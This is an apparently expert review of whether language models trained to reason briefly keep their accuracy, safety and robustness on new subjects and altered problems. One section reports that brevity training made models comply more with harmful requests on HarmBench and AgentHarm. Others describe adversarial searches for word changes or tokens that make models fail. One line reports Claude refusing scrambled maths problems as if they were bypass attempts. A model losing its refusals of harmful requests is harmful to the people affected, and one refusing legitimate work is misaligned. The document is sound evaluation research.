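Hong and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, then tested them on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model chooses one of two words to fill a gap in a sentence. They also tested other researchers' versions of the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, that reason briefly. The cells show accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

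| Version | MATH-500 | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.2 (4,223) | 65.3 (1,858) | 49.0 (9,237) | 61.2 (1,042) |
| Hong and colleagues' preference training | 91.4 (2,033) | 64.2 (835) | 52.5 (4,301) | 62.1 (375) |
| TrEff, reinforcement learning with a length reward | 90.2 (2,413) | 63.2 (1,077) | 44.9 (6,470) | 60.2 (472) |
| DAST, preference training with difficulty-based budgets | 91.2 (3,563) | 65.6 (2,468) | 48.0 (10,819) | 59.4 (1,630) |
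| L1-Exact | 89.8 (3,555) | 63.8 (2,834) | 46.5 (3,235) | 62.9 (2,949) |
| L1-Max | 88.8 (2,016) | 64.0 (983) | 47.0 (2,039) | 62.2 (847) |

With Hong and colleagues' own method, both brevity and accuracy carried over. The model used less than half the tokens on every test except LiveCodeBench, where it used 34% fewer and its accuracy barely changed (33.1% to 33.7%). Its gain on GPQA Diamond was only seven questions out of 198, which is within the noise. Its 1.1-point loss on MMLU is more likely to be real, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions, but that is only 0.3 points more than the 0.8 it lost on MATH-500.

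DAST used 16% fewer tokens on MATH-500 but 33% more on MMLU and 56% more on WinoGrande. The change of subject may not be the only reason for the longer answers, since DAST also lengthened answers on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

L1-Exact wrote roughly 3,000 tokens on each of the three new tests. On WinoGrande, that was nearly three times as many as the original model wrote. The length of its output depends on the number in the prompt.

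Aggarwal and Welleck tested how well a smaller L1 model follows a requested length outside mathematics. The average length error was about 3% on mathematics, 21% on GPQA and LSAT (questions from the American law school admission test), and 41% on MMLU. Another 500 steps of training lowered the errors outside mathematics to 11% and 24%, respectively. Accuracy on GPQA and LSAT rose with the requested length and roughly matched that of a model trained without length control. Extra length helped less on MMLU.

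A model can also save tokens by deciding when to think at all. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 600,000 mathematics solutions with a thinking phase and 600,000 without one. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the models to choose between the two modes. They added the bonus for short correct answers directly to the advantage, so it didn't lower the advantage of long correct answers. The results on GPQA were:

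| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Questions answered without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinks | 47.5 | 24,135 | 0 |
| Never thinks | 35.3 | 8,031 | 100 |
| Has both modes, before reinforcement learning | 41.8 | 16,849 | 44 |
| Has both modes, after reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 11,826 | 31 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model did about as well as one that chose its mode at random. Averaging the first two rows, weighted by how often the model chose each mode, gives 42.1%, almost exactly its score. After reinforcement learning, random choice would give 43.7%, but the model scored 50.4%. It may have learned from mathematics which science questions need thought, or it may have become better at reasoning.

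The model also learned to think more briefly. Its answers with thinking averaged at most about 17,200 tokens, well below 24,135, even assuming that its answers without thinking used none. But its 2.9-point gain over the model that always thinks is within the noise, and that model seems to have had no reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would give both models the same training and vary only the incentive to be brief.

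### Hint Tuning and a prompt that forces brevity

*Hint Tuning* reports a case where accuracy carried over but brevity mostly did not. The method uses an ordinary model, without long reasoning, to judge how much of each trace is necessary:

1. A reasoning model writes a full trace for each of about 1,000 problems.
2. The ordinary model tries the problem with no help, then with longer and longer opening sections of the trace, until it gets the right answer.
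3. The reasoning model trains on only the part of the trace that the ordinary model needed. If it needed none, the training trace is a short statement that the problem requires no deep thinking. If it always failed, the training trace is the full one.

After this training, four models used 47% to 66% fewer reasoning tokens on MATH-500, and their accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.1 points. These counts cover only the thinking phase. In the training examples with almost no reasoning trace, the answer had a median length of 3,882 tokens, so some of the reasoning may have moved into the answer, which would make the reduction in total tokens smaller.

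The next table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, with token counts in thousands in brackets. The last column is for the original models when prompted to give a concise solution of about 8,000 tokens with only the essential steps.

| Model | Original (%) | Hint Tuning (%) | Prompt for brevity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.2 (8.8) | 67.2 (7.7) | 66.2 (8.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.5 (8.4) | 52.0 (10.4) | 46.5 (6.5) |
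| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.6 (7.6) | 58.6 (10.1) | 53.0 (5.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.6 (7.3) | 63.1 (10.5) | 57.1 (4.9) |

With Hint Tuning, the three DeepSeek models kept roughly the same accuracy but wrote 23% to 44% more. On LiveCodeBench, their traces also grew, by 17% to 41%, and their accuracy rose by 0.4 to 9.3 points. Only Qwen3-4B wrote less in both subjects.

*Hint Tuning* interprets the longer traces as a sign that the models reason more fully on unfamiliar material. But the longer traces and the gains on code may simply be side effects of fine-tuning on long examples. Training the same models on 1,000 unshortened traces, one of the paper's baselines, changed trace length in the same direction as Hint Tuning for all four models, on both code and science. It also raised the 32B model's LiveCodeBench score to 65.7%, almost the same as Hint Tuning's 66.0%.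 Science wasn't completely new to the models either, because the training problems included some physics.

The prompt for brevity had a more worrying effect. On the three DeepSeek models, it saved about the same share of tokens in both subjects, but it cost much more accuracy on science:

| Model | Loss on MATH-500 (points) | Loss on GPQA Diamond (points) | Excess drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
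| 7B | 1.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 14B | 0.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| 32B | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Tested only on MATH-500, this prompt would seem to cause almost no loss of accuracy. On science questions, it barely changed the length of Qwen3-4B's answers, and accuracy stayed the same.

The evidence for this excess drop is modest. The paper reports that each model attempted every problem 16 times, but all the GPQA scores are multiples of 1/198, which suggests that each model answered each question only once. If so, each loss has a standard error of about 5 points, and the average loss of 6 points is about twice its own standard error.

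Hong and colleagues also got a different result on the same 7B model with another prompt, Chain of Draft, which asks for at most five words per reasoning step. It removed 37% of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point. The two papers' reported accuracies for the unmodified 7B model differ by 4.5 points, which is more than many of the effects discussed here.

### Refusals, unanswerable questions and languages

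Tests of correct answers miss other abilities that training can damage. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng and colleagues compared brief models with their uncompressed originals on four benchmarks:

- **HarmBench**: 400 harmful requests. The score is the share of responses that another model, Llama Guard 3, classifies as safe.
- **AgentHarm**: 176 harmful tasks that require several steps and the use of tools. A lower score is safer, because it means the model completed less of the harmful work.
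- **FaithEval**: questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. The model should say so.
- **MMLU-ProX**: the questions of MMLU-Pro in 29 languages.

People who checked 513 HarmBench-style judgements agreed with Llama Guard 90% of the time. Every model always chose the most probable next token, so it gave one fixed answer per question.

Zeng and colleagues tested the widest range of methods on Qwen3-8B. TokenSkip removes the less important tokens from a trace, and the preference training is their own method. Their table of token counts leaves out AgentHarm. The scores are percentages, with average token counts in brackets.

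| Version of Qwen3-8B | HarmBench (higher is safer) | AgentHarm (lower is safer) | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 (682) | 55.5 | 75.8 (523) | 65.9 (1,394) |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 (553) | 61.7 | 79.0 (373) | 68.2 (828) |
| L1-Max | 58.0 (505) | 61.3 | 76.2 (326) | 67.2 (767) |
| "Be concise" prompt | 63.0 (880) | 52.0 | 73.4 (518) | 69.0 (1,259) |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 (500) | 54.3 | 75.0 (428) | 60.3 (1,139) |
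| Preference training | 65.0 (648) | 55.4 | 75.0 (452) | 65.6 (1,038) |

#### Refusals

L1 lowered the share of safe responses on HarmBench by 10 to 11 points, about three standard errors. The smaller drops with the other methods and L1's 6-point rise on AgentHarm could be noise.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may overwrite what the model had learned about refusing, or that a shorter trace may leave less room to consider whether a request is harmful. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, because L1 both writes shorter traces than the original model and has had additional training on mathematics. A better control would be a model given the same mathematics training without a length term in the reward.

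The "Be concise" prompt partly tests whether brevity alone makes models less safe, because it doesn't change their weights. It lowered the HarmBench score by 5.8 points on Qwen3-8B, left it unchanged on DeepScaleR-1.5B and raised it by 0.5 points on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is little evidence that it does. The prompt also made responses to harmful requests longer on all three models, perhaps because complying takes more words than refusing.

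Combining safety and length in one score can hide a loss. Zeng and colleagues use

E = (brief model's score / original's score)² × √(original's tokens / brief model's tokens)

and treat values above 1 as a net benefit. A pruned version of QwQ-32B-Preview scored 1.02 on HarmBench, which contributed to their suggestion that pruning may work well at that size. Yet its share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, about as much as L1's. It got a value above 1 only because it used half as many tokens.

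#### Unanswerable questions

On FaithEval, L1-Exact reduced DeepScaleR-1.5B's score from 51.0% to 34.6% and its average response length from 1,125 tokens to 395. L1-Max reduced the score to 36.6%. Both drops are far larger than noise would explain. The 7B versions lost 2 to 4 points, while the 8B versions gained slightly.

Brevity may not be the cause, because another 1.5-billion-parameter model had a similar loss when its responses got longer. Thinkless, a method that trains a model to choose when to think, lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score from 53.2% to 36.4%, while average length rose from 487 tokens to 691. Both losses may come from training on mathematics problems that always have an answer, since such problems never require a model to respond that a question can't be answered.

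#### Languages

L1 raised Qwen3-8B's multilingual score by 1.3 to 2.3 points with over 40% fewer tokens, while TokenSkip lowered it by 5.6 points with 18% fewer. VeriThinker, which trains a model to verify solutions, caused the largest loss, lowering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 35.5% to 25.3%. On MATH-500, *Hint Tuning* reports that VeriThinker scored 92.8% with 35% fewer tokens than the original model, which scored 92.6%. Together, these results give an excess drop of more than 10 points in the multilingual score relative to MATH-500.

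Language may not be the cause, because MMLU-ProX also changes the subject and the question format. Zeng and colleagues report only one score for all 29 languages, so readers can't compare English with the rest.

Their own preference training shows that a brief model can avoid most of these losses. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of general answers in which the better answer was also shorter. It stayed within 1 point of the original on everything except HarmBench, where it lost 3.8 points. The brevity it learned from general answers carried over to easy mathematics but not to hard mathematics. It wrote 19% less in total on GSM8K and MATH-500, with almost no change in accuracy, but 5% to 7% more on AIME.

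### Did output limits or answer extraction distort the scores?

Some of these baselines look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 40.7% on MMLU-ProX, but three models made by merging its weights with those of another model scored 66.1% to 66.3%. Merging is unlikely to have added enough knowledge to raise the score by 25 points.

The paper doesn't state an output limit or how the scoring program extracted answers. At least some tests appear to have had a tight output limit. Qwen3-8B scored 63.0% on MATH-500 but 60.0% on the much harder AIME 2025, where it averaged 13,822 tokens. With the same settings, its MATH-500 score should have been far higher. A strict extraction rule or non-thinking mode could also explain the low MATH-500 score.

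However, truncation doesn't explain the merged models' results well. If a shared token limit had cut off many of the baseline's answers, the baseline's average length should have been close to that limit, and models that finished more often should usually have written less. But the three high-scoring merged models averaged 935 to 996 tokens, compared with 886 for the baseline.

Errors in answer extraction seem a better explanation. The seven models in this group score either 35% to 45% or about 66%, as if some used a format that the extraction program recognised and others often did not. If the baseline's answers were right 66% of the time, the program would have had to miss about 38% of the correct ones to produce a score of 40.7%.

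This makes the multilingual gains hard to trust. The pruned QwQ model gained 7.7 points on MMLU-ProX but wrote more than the original model, so its gain isn't evidence that short reasoning helps. L1's smaller gain could also come from finishing more answers or formatting them better. Truncation is a less likely cause of the losses from TokenSkip and VeriThinker, since both methods shortened the output, but a change of format could still have caused them.

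### How strong a test are GPQA and MMLU?

Researchers often describe GPQA and MMLU as out of distribution for models trained on mathematics. Both benchmarks are outside the training that made the models brief, but not necessarily outside the models' earlier training, since they have been public for years. Hong and colleagues describe GPQA as probably outside their models' training distribution, but they cite Aggarwal and Welleck, who say that GPQA is probably within the training domain of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and place only MMLU outside it.

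Multiple-choice questions also make losses look smaller. If a model can solve a share k of the questions and guesses among m options on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/m

If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, a 10-point fall in the share of questions it knows lowers its score by only 7.5 points on four-option tests such as GPQA and MMLU, and by 5 points on WinoGrande, which has two options. Hong and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on WinoGrande before training and 50.8% after it. Both scores are about what guessing would give, so they provide no evidence that the model kept its ability.

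MMLU is also a weak test of brevity because long reasoning makes little difference to scores on it, so shortening the reasoning can't do much damage. In Hong and colleagues' tests, L1-Exact used almost three times as many tokens as L1-Max and scored about the same (63.8% and 64.0%). L1-Max lost only 2 points on GPQA Diamond with 78% fewer tokens, but 26 points on AIME 2024 with 73% fewer. Brevity hurt it much more on hard problems in mathematics, the subject it trained on, than on questions from new subjects.

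Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, argue that standard benchmarks hide failures of reinforcement learning more generally. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. With reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.0% on MATH either way. When they fine-tuned it to copy solutions, it scored 42.0% after training on the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions. They conclude that a separate test set no longer shows whether a model trained with reinforcement learning can generalise.

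That conclusion is stronger than this experiment supports. A reward for a correct final answer gives the model very little information about any particular question, so reinforcement learning may be a poor way to memorise a test set, even if its questions are quite different from those used in training.

In another, more direct experiment, they trained models on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems that were progressively less similar. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. Each figure is uncertain because the sets are so small, but the results got worse at every step for both models. The models were trained without a length penalty, so the result is about reinforcement learning in general. Running the same test on long and short versions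 of one model would show whether brevity makes the decline steeper.

Chen and colleagues also found that averages can hide differences. They trained five models, each on one difficulty level of MATH, and the models' average scores across all levels were within 1.5 points of each other. On the hardest level, however, the model trained on it beat the average of the others by 9.1 points, partly because it was tested on its own training problems. An average across languages could also hide failures in a few of them. If a brief model lost 20 points in 3 of MMLU-ProX's 29 languages and nothing in the others, its overall score would fall by only about 2 points.

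## Do brief reasoners withstand reworded and altered problems?

Changing a problem's wording, numbers or conditions lowers many models' accuracy, and the few available comparisons suggest that the drop is larger when reasoning is short. Models with short reasoning dropped about 4 to 24 points more than related models with long reasoning, but these models differ in more than reasoning length. None of the studies below tested both a model trained to reason briefly in words and its original version on the same altered problems.

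### New numbers and new methods

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. A template for the earlier pencil problem might read "[Name] buys x boxes of y pencils and gives away z pencils", with the answer xy − z and the condition that z is no more than xy. They used a program to fill in the variables, generating 50 versions of each question, and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

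Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new set, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training, which is plausible. Slightly easier numbers in the originals would also have raised most scores together, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions.

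They also treat the variation between test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were around 15 points apart. But if a model had an 80% chance of solving any question, whatever the numbers, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. A gap of 15 points is therefore weak evidence that particular numbers confuse the model.

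Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, went further and changed the method that a problem requires. Twelve PhD students rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways, changing as little text as possible. The original method still solves a simple perturbation but fails on a hard one. One of their problems shows the difference:

- **Original.** Ten people sit around a table, and three of them are picked at random. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 possible trios and 10 consecutive ones, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.
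- **Simple perturbation (invented here).** Eleven people sit around the table. The same method gives 11/165 = 1/15.
- **Hard perturbation (from the benchmark).** The three give presentations in a specific order. What is the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third? The second presenter now has to be in the middle, which is true of 20 of the 720 ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36.

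Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one and followed the original solution, arriving at an answer of 1/12.

The table shows some of the early results, from models that are now several generations old.

| Model | Original (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
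| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The two strongest models lost almost nothing on the simple perturbations. All the models lost at least 14 points on the hard ones, but part of that drop reflects the problems' greater difficulty rather than fragility. After reading 20 wrong answers from each model, Huang and colleagues attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions.

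Memorisation was much clearer in an older model, MetaMath-13B. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7% of their simple perturbations. On problems from the test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple perturbations.

Comparing the two Gemini models gives a rough test of short against long reasoning, since Flash Thinking is the reasoning version of Flash. Flash lost 5.4 points on the simple perturbations and 21.1 on the hard ones, while Flash Thinking lost 1.4 and 14.3. Flash therefore lost 3.9 and 6.8 points more, but with 279 problems these differences are only about 1 and 1.5 standard errors if the scores are independent. The two models also had different training, so the length of their reasoning may not be the only cause.

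Still, a larger excess drop on hard perturbations would fit the earlier argument about underestimated difficulty. Hard perturbations can raise the number of tokens a problem needs while barely changing how it looks, whereas changing only the numbers usually leaves the number of steps the same.

### One changed word

*MSCR* describes an automatic search for a single word change that makes a model fail. For each word in a question, a program collects replacements from a dictionary of synonyms, the model's word representations and a second language model. It tries them one at a time and stops when the target model gives a wrong answer. One successful change replaced "Josh" with "he".

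The twelve open models tested include two pairs built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math. In each pair, DeepSeek trained its version on long reasoning traces, while Qwen's version writes ordinary short solutions. The token counts are for unaltered GSM8K questions.

| Model | Tokens | GSM8K, before → after (%) | MATH-500, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,205 | 93.7 → 68.2 | 92.8 → 78.6 |
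| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 305 | 94.1 → 54.8 | 83.2 → 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,754 | 83.1 → 57.5 | 81.2 → 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 307 | 85.9 → 36.0 | 76.2 → 49.8 |

The short reasoners lost more accuracy than their counterparts in all four comparisons. On GSM8K, where the models in each pair started with similar accuracy, the short reasoner's drop was larger by 13.7 points for the 7B models and 24.3 points for the 1.5B models. On MATH-500, it was larger by 7.4 and 8.4 points, respectively. These differences are much too large to be sampling noise.

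However, the search exaggerates every model's losses because it gives each model many chances to fail, and the models sampled their answers with some randomness. If a model has a 0.1% chance of failing a question regardless of the wording, and the program tries 200 versions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. The excess drops may therefore show that short reasoning is less reliable from one attempt to the next, rather than more sensitive to wording. The search also chose changes separately for each model, so the two models in a pair did not answer the same altered questions.

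A transfer test avoids the repeated attempts. When OpenAI's o3 answered the GSM8K questions that the search had altered to defeat Gemma-3-27B, its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.5%. Random failures by Gemma would not carry over to o3, so the changes themselves must have had an effect. But it seems likely that at least some of them altered a question's meaning, because o3's drop of 15.9 points was not far below Gemma's 20.3, even though the search had targeted only Gemma. o3 may therefore have lost some points for answering the new questions correctly.

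Answers to the altered questions were also longer. On GSM8K, the 7B long reasoner's average rose by 82%, from 1,205 tokens to 2,190, while its short counterpart's rose by only 8%, from 305 to 331. Perhaps something odd in the questions led the long reasoner to check its work more. The search could also explain the increase, because it keeps the versions that produced wrong answers, and wrong answers tend to be longer anyway.

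### Scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, kept the mathematics and the answer of each problem and scrambled its text. They applied 13 transformations to the problems of AIME 2024 and 2025:

- **Changed words.** They inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives, replaced words with their opposites, or wrapped words in meaningless symbols. A key in the prompt explained the last two.
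- **Two problems mixed together.** The lines, words or characters of two problems alternated, and the model had to solve only the first problem.
- **Reversed order.** They reversed the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters within each word.
- **Text in a grid.** The characters ran in a zigzag across several rows, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth along the rows or columns.

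Except for "not not", which needs no explanation, each prompt stated the rule and included an instruction to recover the original problem before solving it. The benchmark therefore tests decoding and then mathematics.

Two of the three closed models lost little accuracy under the transformations, with average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average drops for the open models were as high as 54%, including 53% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

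All the models handled the changed words fairly well, and the open models had the most trouble with reversed text and grids. Breaking words into separate characters was especially damaging. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B scored zero when the characters of two problems alternated or when the text ran in a zigzag. Text direction also mattered, with Gemini scoring 99% on AIME 2024 when the text ran back and forth along the rows but 65% when it ran along the columns.

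Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to bypass its rules. A refusal doesn't show whether Claude could have solved the problem.

The 32,000-token output limit may also have lowered the scores, because Golikov and colleagues counted unfinished answers as wrong. In Wu, Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-30B-Thinking averaged 17,300 tokens on unaltered AIME 2025 problems, which would leave less than half of the limit for decoding. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle problems and solved none, so many of its answers probably hit the limit.

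Truncation can't explain all the failures, though. On the problems that ran along the columns, Qwen3 averaged 13,000 tokens and solved about 1%. At most 13/32 of its answers, or 41%, could therefore have reached the 32,000-token limit. At least 59% must have finished, and nearly all of those were wrong.

These results don't show how brief reasoners would do, because GPT-5.4 and Claude both ran at very high reasoning effort and the benchmark has no results at lower settings. Brevity could plausibly hurt, since a model usually has to write out the decoded problem before it can solve it, and a model trained to skip such steps might make more decoding errors.

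### When a token limit looks like fragility

If altered problems lead to longer answers, a fixed token limit cuts off more of them. This can lower accuracy even when the reasoning is as good as before. In this invented example, the model is right on 95% of the traces it finishes and 20% of those that the limit cuts off. The alteration lowers the share that finish from 90% to 60%. By the truncation formula given earlier,

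original problems: 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 20% = 87.5%

altered problems: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20% = 65.0%

Accuracy falls by 22.5 points, and all of the drop comes from the limit.

The same limit can make a brief reasoner look more robust than it is. Suppose the brief version of this model finishes 99% of its traces on both sets of problems, but its accuracy on finished traces falls from 88% to 78%. If cut-off traces are still 20% accurate, its overall accuracy falls from 87.3% to 77.4%, a drop of 9.9 points. The excess drop is 9.9 − 22.5 = −12.6 points. A reader would conclude that brevity protects the model, although only the brief version's reasoning got worse.

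The length increases that *MSCR* reports are large enough for this to matter. A 2,048-token limit would fit the 7B long reasoner's average answer to an original GSM8K question but cut off its average answer to an altered one. Researchers can separate the two effects by reporting the share of finished traces in each of the four cells, or by raising the limit until nearly every trace finishes.

### Which problems are fragile?

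In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, the prediction competition described earlier, Štefánik and colleagues change a problem in up to seven ways: rewording, new names, a new setting, irrelevant information, typos, expert edits that keep the answer, and expert edits that leave it with no solution.

Ishraq and colleagues label a problem only if the model always solves the original. They call its answer robust if the model's largest drop under any type of change is at most 10 points, and "spurious" if that drop is 25 points or more. Anything in between gets no label.

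Basing the label on the largest drop makes it very sensitive to small differences in reliability. Suppose a model attempts each of seven altered versions ten times and has the same chance of success every time. A drop of at least 25 points then means that it solved some version no more than seven times. This happens on about 8% of problems if its chance of success is 95%, and on about 40% if its chance is 90%. If brevity made a model only slightly less reliable, this test could make it look far more fragile.

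Results on individual problems are noisy too. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on one problem fell from 60% to 30% when the organisers added typos. If the model made ten attempts at each version, as the round percentages suggest, the drop is only about 1.4 standard errors.

In Ishraq and colleagues' data, fragility seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model. In all 20 pairs where two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed. The researchers therefore tried to predict the labels from difficulty, which they measured by how many tokens Qwen3.5-4B wrote on a problem. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate that token count from each model's internal state before it began to answer.

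Their method predicted that easier problems would be robust. It got 28 of 34 labels right, while a fixed guess for each model got 18 and a rule based on the length of the problem's text got 24. On the competition's hidden problems, its advantage was only one case for small models (10 of 14 against 9) and two in the main contest (14 of 21 against 12).

Given a random pair of competition problems, one robust and one fragile, the method rated the robust one as easier 88% of the time. On problems from MATH, the relation reversed, and the method rated the robust one as easier only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

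The reversal may come from how the organisers altered the problems. On MATH, moving a problem to a new setting hurt performance the most, and the organisers did this to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest, so models had more chances to fail on the easy ones. Among the 39 problems without this change, the easier ones were again more robust, but Ishraq and colleagues chose this subset after seeing the reversal.

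Many of the competition labels seem to depend on whether a model detects a contradictory premise, although that estimate rests on seven problems. Ishraq and colleagues examined this further using contradictory versions of AMC problems and a 16,000-token limit. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B didn't flag the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the original problem's answer. Qwen3.5-4B reached the limit in 79% of attempts without declining to answer. Long reasoning can therefore also fail on impossible problems, while using far more tokens.

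Contradictions may be harder to detect in familiar problems. In another test, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B detected 23% of the contradictions in the fifth of problems whose text was most predictable to the model, and 39% in the least predictable fifth. Truncation explains part of this difference, since 40% of attempts hit the limit in the most predictable fifth and 24% in the least predictable. Among attempts that finished, the relation between predictability and detection was weaker but still present.

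#### Reasoning effort in gpt-oss-120b

The same data allow a small comparison of effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took part at three settings. Adding the public and hidden problems together gives these counts:

| Effort | Labelled problems | Robust | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 7 | 58 |
| Medium | 18 | 12 | 67 |
| High | 18 | 15 | 83 |

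Robustness rises with effort, but the gap between low and high effort is only about 1.5 standard errors. The settings are also measured on different sets of problems, because a problem is labelled for a setting only if that setting always solves the original version. The problems labelled for low effort are probably mostly easier ones, which would favour low effort if easier problems are more robust. But if robustness depends mainly on the problem, the rise could simply reflect which problems each setting happened to solve. A fair test would compare the three settings only on problems that all of them always solve.

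### Compressed reasoning on altered questions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?*, tested two compression methods on altered questions, TokenSkip (the token-removal method discussed earlier) and their own UCoT. In UCoT, a small model condenses a line of reasoning into numerical vectors. The main model reads these vectors along with the question, then writes a shorter trace of its own.

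Either an automatic paraphraser reworded the questions, or a program replaced some of their characters. The table shows accuracy for versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with both methods set to use about 70% of the original tokens.

| Version | GSM8K, original question | GSM8K, paraphrased | GSM8K, changed characters | MATH-500, original question | MATH-500, paraphrased | MATH-500, changed characters |
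|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 92.2 | – | – | 61.6 | – | – |
| TokenSkip | 85.7 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| UCoT | 88.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 58.8 | 56.3 | 56.7 |

Li and colleagues did not run the uncompressed model on the altered questions, so their results don't show whether compressed models lose more accuracy on them than the uncompressed model would. They compare every score with the uncompressed model's score on the original questions, so each reported drop combines the loss from compression with the loss from altering the questions. For example, they report that TokenSkip lost 13.2 points on paraphrased GSM8K questions, but 6.5 of those come from compression and 6.8 from paraphrasing (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). If the uncompressed model also lost 6.8 points from paraphrasing, compression would have had no effect on robustness. That is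 possible, since an automatic paraphraser can damage a question by dropping a number or a condition.

The results suggest that the method of compression matters. UCoT lost fewer points than TokenSkip in all four of these comparisons, and in all four with Llama-3.1-8B. However, one of the baselines is uncertain, because the paper's main results list TokenSkip's score on the original MATH-500 questions at this setting as 52.0%, not 56.6%. Measured from 52.0%, its score of 52.7% on the paraphrased questions would be a slight gain.

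On paraphrased GSM8K questions, neither method's outputs got much longer. TokenSkip's average fell from 224 tokens to 215, and UCoT's rose from 194 to 200. Similarly, the short reasoners' answers barely grew in MSCR's GSM8K results. Brief reasoners may therefore be less likely to hit a token limit on altered questions, but they also don't seem to do extra reasoning when the wording is unfamiliar.

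### Reasoning in internal vectors

The most direct comparison involves models that don't write out their reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested latent reasoning, in which a model works through typically around ten internal vectors before it answers. Two of these models, CODI and CoLaR, each share a base with a model that reasons in words, so the accuracy of each pair can be compared on original and altered questions.

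They placed one of two kinds of text before the question. The first was a string of five tokens, chosen by a program that used the model's internals to search for tokens that would make the model answer wrongly. The second was one of 30 plain facts that contain a number, such as "A week has 7 days." The last column shows the average share of correct answers that stayed correct when such a fact was added.

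| Model | Reasoning | GSM8K, original (%) | With five chosen tokens (%) | Correct answers kept after a fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Words | 40.7 | 25.3 | 72.6 |
| CODI, same base | Vectors | 56.0 | 3.9 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Words | 77.3 | 61.4 | 85.7 |
| CoLaR, same base | Vectors | 27.3 | 0.2 | 32.2 |

With the chosen tokens, the excess drop was 36.8 points for CODI and 11.2 for CoLaR. CoLaR's excess drop was smaller only because its original accuracy was low. It kept less than 1% of that accuracy, while its counterpart kept 79%.

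The search may have been more effective against the latent models than against the models that reason in words, because it relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the answer. Chen and colleagues calculated these directly through the latent models' internal vectors. Gradients don't pass as easily through a written trace, because the model picks each word as a separate choice.

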